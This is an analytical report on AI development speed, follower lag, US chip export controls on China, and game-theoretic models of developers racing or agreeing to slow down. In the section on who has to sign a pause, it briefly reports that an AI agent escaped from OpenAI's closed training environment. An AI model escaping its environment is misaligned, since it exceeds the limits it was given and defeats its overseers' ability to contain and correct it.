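progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

A leader with 14 times as many AI researchers as its rival, all equally good, but the same compute for experiments would progress 4.3 times as fast. If it also had 14 times as much compute for experiments, it would progress 14 times as fast. The second case is closer to reality, because a developer with more chips can divide them between running AI researchers and running experiments.

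Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below half. In the equation, if labour and experimental compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so AI's share falls to 55% of 80%, or 44%. If Tadepalli is right, AI researchers matter less than METR's figure suggests and compute matters more. That would not help followers much, because MiniMax and Z.ai already needed most of their research compute for exploratory work.

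The equation probably exaggerates what extra copies can do. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which is much more than a team of ten achieves. Some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a tenth of a project consists of such steps and any number of copies can share the rest. A thousand copies would finish it 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and 14,000 copies would finish it 10 times as fast, so a rival with fewer chips would be only slightly slower.

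Work that AI does badly has a similar effect. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers a laboratory that spends half its time on tasks other than coding, where each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even instant coding could at most double its output. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but the analysis behind that judgement is redacted.

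### Have followers fallen further behind?

Mozilla put the gap between leaders and followers at 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 1 September 2026. The gap should have been much larger if AI research were already pulling the leaders away. A leader that sped up in October 2025 from the frontier's usual 14 points a year to 1.9 times that pace would have gained about 12 extra points by September 2026. Followers that started 7 points behind and kept improving at the old pace would then have been nearly 20 points behind.

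Followers may have sped up too, with the help of their own models, purchased access or distillation. The leaders' extra progress may also be in unreleased models, which would not appear on a public index until their release. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, with no other change of pace, and that the acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs and how developers allocate their compute. Similar figures from followers would help distinguish these explanations.

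### Cheaper inference for everyone

As costs fall, a rival with 7% of the leader's compute can reach any fixed amount of work sooner. If the price of a given benchmark score keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, a rival with 7% of the leader's budget could afford the leader's present amount of work, at its present quality, in 14 to 20 months. If it bought no new chips and relied only on the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, it would need about 29 months.

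The leader's chips also become more productive in the meantime, so it can still run 14 times as many copies as the rival. A company that only wants its customer emails answered has no use for the extra copies. In research, though, the leader can use the savings to run more experiments, so the rival has to match a larger programme than it set out to.

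## What can export controls still achieve?

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Officials had been following research on scaling laws, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. If larger training runs made better models, a country without the best chips would struggle to build the best models. Diminishing returns weaken that reasoning because they let a developer with fewer chips come closer to the leaders. But developers also need chips to run experiments, serve customers and operate AI agents, and a shortage limits all of these even when larger training runs bring little improvement.

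### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered both AI chips and the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that produce advanced chipmaking tools, soon adopted similar restrictions. Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023 and began requiring licences for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed the rules for chipmaking equipment and foreign-made products.

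US policy then changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In April the Trump administration started requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in May it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It relented on the H20 in July, but by then China's government had its own objections and restricted H20 imports, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) recounts.

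The policy on sales of the much stronger H200 dates from January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It applies to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This number is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes, and the H200 scores about 15,800. Exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US government receives a quarter of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

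The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, but far fewer reached the mainland. A US official told Congress in July that exports so far were "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first approved deliveries followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy perhaps 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Meanwhile, the head of the bureau was pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

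Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

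The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling.

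### What a shortage of chips restricts

By the earlier lag formula, halving a follower's compute adds about three months to its lag if the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year. Flattening returns to pretraining don't change this added lag, but they make models three months apart more alike.

The other uses of chips respond differently. The table assumes that a follower loses half its chips and keeps all its staff. The figure for experiments uses Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress scales with experimental compute to the power 0.45.

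| Use of chips | Effect of losing half | If pretraining returns diminish further |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | Three more months of lag | Same lag, smaller quality gap |
| Experiments | 27% slower progress from the follower's own research | Larger effect, because better methods matter more |
| Serving customers | Half as many tokens to sell | Same loss of sales, but buyers have less reason to prefer the leader's model |
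| Running agents | Half as many agents | Same loss of agents |

A developer short of chips can also choose which uses to cut. MiniMax and Z.ai used less than a quarter of their research compute for final training runs, so a company in their position could lose half its chips and still finish its next model on schedule by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. Controls meant to prevent the training of strong models therefore affect other uses first.

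A government could protect the final run too, by giving one developer a large share of the country's chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that this ability to concentrate chips matters more than national totals. It judges that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000, and possibly to keep pace as American companies move to 300,000 or 500,000. On current trends, though, a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder to assemble. If returns flatten and larger runs stop being worth the money, leaders will stop enlarging them, and runs may never grow too large for China to match.

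### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have more chips than export controls were meant to allow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power at the time.

Epoch reached its estimate of smuggled compute in two ways. It first added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected,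 which gave 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales and gave 700,000. Both methods are imprecise. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers and said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang,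 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Better enforcement would probably change the lag less than these numbers suggest. If China lost the third of its compute that is smuggled, the formula above implies that its developers would fall just under two months further behind. Legal sales of a million H200s would have increased China's compute at the end of 2025 by about half, from roughly two million H100-equivalents, and shortened the lag by just under two months. Both estimates assume that every developer's compute would change in the same proportion. But the smuggled chips include many from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which are better than anything China can buy legally, so the leading Chinese developers may depend on smuggling more than the average suggests.

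Renting chips through the cloud is a bigger gap in the controls, and it was mostly legal until November. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world total, and that most of this is rented through the cloud or supplied by domestic companies. The chips that Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025 made up just over 5% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

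Some Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule seemed to permit this for a year. In May 2026 the bureau said the 2023 licence requirement had applied all along (Quartz, 2026). But its guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and nobody has published a count of how many had arrived.

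The November rule should make renting harder, at least on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule's purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule's text, as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), refers specifically to training advanced models.

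A data centre just under the threshold of 760 H200s could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in five months and R1's additional training in eight days. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. The threshold applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, so a developer could also rent from several separate sites. That wouldn't help much with one large training run, but it would work well for experiments and for running agents.

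Chip controls have no direct effect on the two remaining leaks, distillation and downloadable weights. A company needs only customer access to an American model to distil it, and followers can use distillation to reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Jessica Brandt proposes financial sanctions and trade blacklisting for companies that distil without permission, since they currently face few consequences (*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). When Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, American hosts can run the model on chips that the developer could not buy.

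### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of DeepSeek's success to earlier versions of the controls, which let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip nearly as good as those the leaders used. DeepSeek's early models therefore provide little evidence of what a capable company could do without such chips, although many people concluded after R1 appeared that the controls had failed. CSIS still expects controls "at best" to slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and only if the United States can prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei from offering a real alternative to Nvidia.

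DeepSeek V4 is a better test because DeepSeek released it two and a half years after the 2023 rules. Chris McGuire, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, takes it as proof that the controls work. V4 trailed the American frontier by several months, and DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. DeepSeek had earlier blamed V3.2's narrower world knowledge on less total training compute. A company has some reason to exaggerate such problems, but turning away paying customers loses revenue, and Moonshot also turned them away three months later.

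It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. US officials claim that it used smuggled Blackwell chips, and McGuire notes that the V4 report, unlike the V3 report, does not name the training chips. If the officials are right, V4 is evidence that DeepSeek needed American chips and that the controls did not stop it from getting them.

McGuire argues that closing the loopholes would turn a lead of seven months into one of years. Under the lag formula, the United States would have to cut Chinese developers' effective compute by about 98% to increase the lag from seven months to two years immediately. Freezing their training compute is more realistic. If it stopped growing while the leaders' kept increasing fivefold a year, the lag would grow by about seven months a year and pass two years in 2029. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, and followers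 keep up with those improvements, the lag would grow by only five months a year. Either way, the controls would have to work almost perfectly for years, which they have not done so far.

Another argument is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. V4's attention design saves storage, as one might expect from a company short of chips. But an efficiency gain narrows the gap only while the leaders lack it, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on far more hardware. McGuire sees V4's design as a sign that Chinese developers are keeping up with advances that American companies are also making in private.

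Nobody can observe how much further along Chinese developers would be without the controls, so none of these arguments can settle the question. Their lag has averaged about seven months since 2023, a period in which the controls were both tightened and loosened. Plausibly, the controls have only partly offset the advantages that followers normally have, such as copying and distillation.

### Huawei's chips

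Controls on chip sales, unlike controls on chipmaking tools, give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* describes local companies gaining ground as the government pushes data centres to buy domestic chips. DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at the government's direction. In December 2026 it said the newer Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is evidence of inference on Chinese chips, but DeepSeek has not disclosed what share of its traffic they handle.

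Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, Epoch expects memory to become less of a problem and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to become the main one, with Huawei three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030. Fear of Huawei was one of the reasons for the H200 decision, and McGuire objected to the decision on these grounds in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

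Much of the effect of export controls comes from the controls on chipmaking tools and memory. Bans on Nvidia's chips create demand for Huawei's, but Huawei cannot make enough to meet it. If it could, the bans would mainly transfer sales from an American company to a Chinese one.

Huang argues that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in this, and the events of 2026 don't support the hope that sales alone would keep China dependent. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. The Chinese government kept them out while its own companies were short of chips, apparently because it cared more about building a domestic industry than about relieving the shortage. The controls may have led to that preference, but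 it has persisted since they were lifted.

### Controlling the models themselves

The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Efficiency gains would have made that threshold almost useless within two years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The November 2026 rule formally deleted the controls on model weights.

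On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although a 2026 executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

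An order like this can delay access to an ability only until a developer outside American control offers something similar. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 three days before the order, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on one index about five months later. Even if the order had stayed in force, foreign users would have waited only that long for a comparable model, which they could have downloaded and kept. They might have waited longer for one that matched Fable 5 on harder tests, where Chinese models do worse. Followers also can't distill a model while it is withdrawn, which could set them back a little.

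Five months could be enough to repair the software flaws that a new model can find, or to test its safeguards. But the American developer loses sales during the most profitable part of the model's life, and repeated withdrawals would encourage foreign customers to choose models that the US government cannot shut off. These orders are therefore better suited to short delays for a specific purpose than to keeping a model from foreign users.

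### A lead, a delay or a larger share

Whether export controls can preserve a lasting lead depends partly on how the lead is measured. Fogelson and colleagues point out that measures with a ceiling and measures without one may call for opposite policies. Controls can only delay followers from catching up on a measure with a ceiling, while on a measure without one the leader can stay ahead as long as its compute advantage doesn't shrink. Controls can help maintain that advantage, but the record since 2022 gives little reason to expect them to widen it much.

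Export controls can still delay rivals, probably by a few months. Each halving of a rival's compute adds about three months, and the leaks all look too large to ignore.

Export controls most clearly affect how much AI each country can run. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting China's own chips, according to Epoch AI. Halving a country's chips halves the number of AI agents it can run. Distillation and flattening returns to pretraining don't change this, although better software can offset some of the loss. A country that can run more agents could also build better models if agents take over more of the research.

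A larger share of computing power does not guarantee a larger share of users. In the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion of V4, Michael Horowitz argues that the more important race is for adoption, which cheap, open models can win even if they are slightly inferior. Chinese models already hold most of the top places on OpenRouter. But Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Export controls can help keep the revenue and the data centres American, but they have not stopped customers elsewhere from choosing Chinese models.

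## Does a crowded frontier make developers race harder?

Testing a new model for dangers takes time and chips that a developer could use to release it sooner or make it better. In a *race*, developers give up some of this testing to finish ahead of each other. Researchers have studied such races mathematically for more than a decade, but they disagree about whether close rivals are more dangerous than distant ones, mainly because they assume different things about how a race works.

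### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

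A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if e = 1. The range of skill, μ, determines how much corner-cutting helps. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which matters a lot if skills range from 0 to 0.5 and very little if they range from 0 to 10.

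In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All teams then settle on the same safety level, at which none can gain by changing its choice alone (an *equilibrium*). Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

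s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own skill and in which all skills are public. If skills are public, the most skilled team always wins, and it takes just enough precautions that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting its own. The winner's safety level then equals its lead divided by e. The table shows the risk of disaster for μ = 2, calculated from their formulas.

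| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Reducing hostility or giving skill a larger role never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does. When skills are public, this is because the leader's average lead over the runner-up shrinks, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

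Knowing rivals' positions can raise the danger, because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut back on safety. But when hostility is low and skill matters little, making all skills public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

### When closeness makes a race safer

In this model the smallest lead decides the race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relaxed both assumptions for two players in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If luck also affects who wins, players that learn from public information that they are close cut safety, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly settles the race. The race also becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because each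 player relies on the other's caution. This suggests that a crowded frontier is more dangerous, because many developers release their own models.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly choose between deploying a risky technology and waiting until they understand it better. Unlike in the 2013 model, waiting makes the technology safer. A very hostile state that is behind will gamble on inferior technology if it is capable enough to win with it. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so the shared risk falls. A less hostile or weaker laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. The patterns were similar with three players, though two leaders and one laggard were sometimes the safest combination.

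Rivals can also restrain each other if they can respond to each other's choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Once the best AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

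The outcome depends on the hazard rate λ, which measures how likely a disaster is at any moment while AI is ahead of safety research. In the simplest version, λ is constant:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

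When firms keep to a safe pace, the leader may pause until its rival catches up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research. Being close in capability therefore helps them cooperate. In the 2013 model, by contrast, it makes teams cut corners, because they choose only once.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms with more similar technology are more likely to deploy too early, but that a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experience.

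### More than two developers

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between two identical players, but notes that the real race may include companies and smaller states. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models any number of firms, each dividing its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

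Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put illustrative numbers on the effect of adding rivals. The labs are in a period when AI increasingly does AI research, and each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least:

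N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ, which is 0.075, measures how much a month's head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
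| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

A rule that slowed all the labs together would be worthwhile at 0.25%. A lab acting alone would need a higher figure before slowing down, because it counts only its own share of the hazard and hopes to take the prize from the others.

These figures show a direction and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The table also excludes any hazard that an extra lab adds merely by existing. If every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, each may race less as the field grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

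### Smaller leads and smaller prizes

Flattening returns can shrink the leader's lead, make winning matter less, or both. In the 2013 model with public skills, if the lead falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while e, which measures how much winning matters, stays at 1, the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. If e also halves, to 0.5, the risk stays at 40%. Convergence therefore makes the race more dangerous only if it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks e.

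That calculation treats the benefit of cutting corners as fixed. If a developer moves chips from safety work to a larger training run, flattening returns reduce that benefit too. But skipping two months of testing brings a release forward by two months, however flat the returns are.

Gan's formula can also be used to compare the effects of the prize and the number of rivals. If the prize is initially worth three times what each lab would have without it, cutting it by two thirds lowers the hazard reduction that three labs demand from 8.3% to 4.5%. With the smaller prize, it would take nine labs to bring the figure back to 8.3%, so a large enough fall in the prize can outweigh a large increase in the number of labs.

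Smaller rewards also favour restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A hazard rate of 0.7 falls between them and allows either racing or a safe pace. If flattening halves both α and β, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The same hazard rate is then above both, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Flattening affects spending more than it affects release dates. In Raman and colleagues' model, developers invest to win comparisons with their rivals. Under Arena's chess-style formula, an extra rating point changes the win rate about three times as much when two models are equally rated as when they are 400 points apart. But if ratings rise with the logarithm of investment, a developer that already invests ten times as much gets only a tenth as many points from each extra dollar, so closeness alone cannot make up for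 the lower return.

Being first can still bring a prize after models converge in quality, because the prize may depend on the order of arrival instead of the size of the lead. In Gan's contest, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, however similar their models are. Flattening returns to pretraining do not shorten a follower's lag in months either, so the leader may still have time to sign up customers or use its model for research. RAND, an American policy research organisation, modelled the trade-off between a first-mover advantage and the perceived risks of artificial general intelligence, and found that the incentives still favour acceleration.

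Being first is worth less if customers can easily switch when a follower catches up. In Gan's model, halving κ to represent this cuts the share of compute that three labs spend on capability research from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. The race would disappear if every lab published all its findings immediately, since none could get ahead. Open-weight releases fall well short of that because they come after a delay and developers keep some of their research private.

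### How people behave in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying.

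The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either, but their rival's last move did. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

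Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, which is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' theory. This evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and found a statistically significant effect in only one of its two fullest versions. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike a shared catastrophe.

### What developers have done

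By SemiAnalysis's count, leading developers have released models about four times as often in the era of agents as in the early scaling era. Racing could explain this, but developers can also now improve a model through post-training without a new pretraining run, and AI helps with some of the work. Shorter intervals between releases don't necessarily mean less testing, since a company can test several models at once.

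OpenAI's choice of a smaller model for GPT-5 is better evidence of competitive pressure, because Epoch AI attributes it partly to Anthropic's lead in coding. But this is an outsider's interpretation, and it concerns the model's size, not its safety.

Some leading developers have held models back. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got a model of similar strength. A company that cared only about releasing first would not have waited so long, but withholding a model can also help it compete, because it can use the model for its own research and rivals cannot distil it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding progress can make a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside pressure can also delay a release, as when OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

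To show that rivalry reduces caution, researchers would need to know how long a company had planned to test a model and whether it cut the tests short after a competitor's launch, and they can't learn either from release dates.

Companies' own statements are more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its standards, but not that it ever lowered them for that reason.

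In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect established companies, so the executives' statements alone do not prove that they feel forced to race.

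Later that month, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan expects it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from moving faster.

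## Can many close rivals agree to slow down or hold to safety limits?

If the leading developers all stopped training stronger models until safety research caught up, they would stay ahead only until the best developer outside the agreement matched them, so their lead limits how long they can wait. When many developers are close rivals, that lead is short, and any of several outsiders could end it.

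### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the signatories are L months ahead of the best outsider. They continue at a fraction f of the frontier's normal pace, and the outsider continues at a fraction g of it. The outsider catches up after:

time = L / (g − f)

If the signatories stop completely and the outsider carries on as normal, f is 0, g is 1 and the time is L. The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public model in early December 2026, so a pause by the leading American companies could last about three months. Those companies also have stronger unreleased models. If these add four months to the lead, after allowing for any models outsiders are holding back, the pause could last seven months. Four months is a generous assumption, since the evidence on release delays suggests a few weeks to three months.

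| Signatories' pace | Time with a 3-month lead | Time with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 3 months | 7 months |
| Half of normal | 6 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters of normal | 12 months | 28 months |

A partial slowdown lasts longer because it uses up the signatories' lead more gradually, but it does not gain any more delay unless the outsider slows down too. In 14 months at half pace, the signatories make seven months' worth of progress, so they reach any given capability at most seven months later than they otherwise would have.

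The outsider might well slow down, because followers copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' output, and they would have less to copy if the leaders released nothing new. Export controls could also slow it. Losing half its chips slows a follower's own research by 27%, according to the equation used earlier for research progress. If its overall pace fell by as much, signatories working at half pace with a seven-month lead would stay ahead for about 30 months instead of 14.

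### Who has to sign

A company that stops alone has a much shorter lead, because its nearest rivals are other American companies. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argues that cautious developers need shared rules so they are not left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

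Adding one Chinese company to an American agreement would do little to lengthen a pause. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1.8 points above Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 2.5 points above DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, or about seven and nine weeks of progress at the frontier's usual 14 points a year. If Moonshot signed and Z.ai did not, the signatories could pause roughly seven weeks longer before an outsider caught up. A long pause requires nearly every developer close to the frontier to join, which in effect gives each of them a veto.

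An agreement that every developer must accept becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each independently has a 90% chance of accepting, three developers all accept 73% of the time and ten do so 35% of the time. Real decisions are not independent, and a government could bring in all its companies at once. This is one reason talks between the United States and China matter more than one would expect from the number of companies.

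### Why more signatories make cheating more tempting

A signatory can also break the agreement in secret. Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, in which players cooperate today because cheating would cost them cooperation later. As an illustration, suppose n equal developers share a market under an agreement. A cheater takes the whole market until the others find out after d months. They all then race, and each earns half as much as it did under the agreement. If developers value each month's income 2% less than the month before, it pays to keep the agreement as long as:

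n ≤ (1 − 0.5 × 0.98^d) / (1 − 0.98^d)

| Months until the others find out | Largest stable group if a cheater takes the whole market | Largest stable group if a cheater takes half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |

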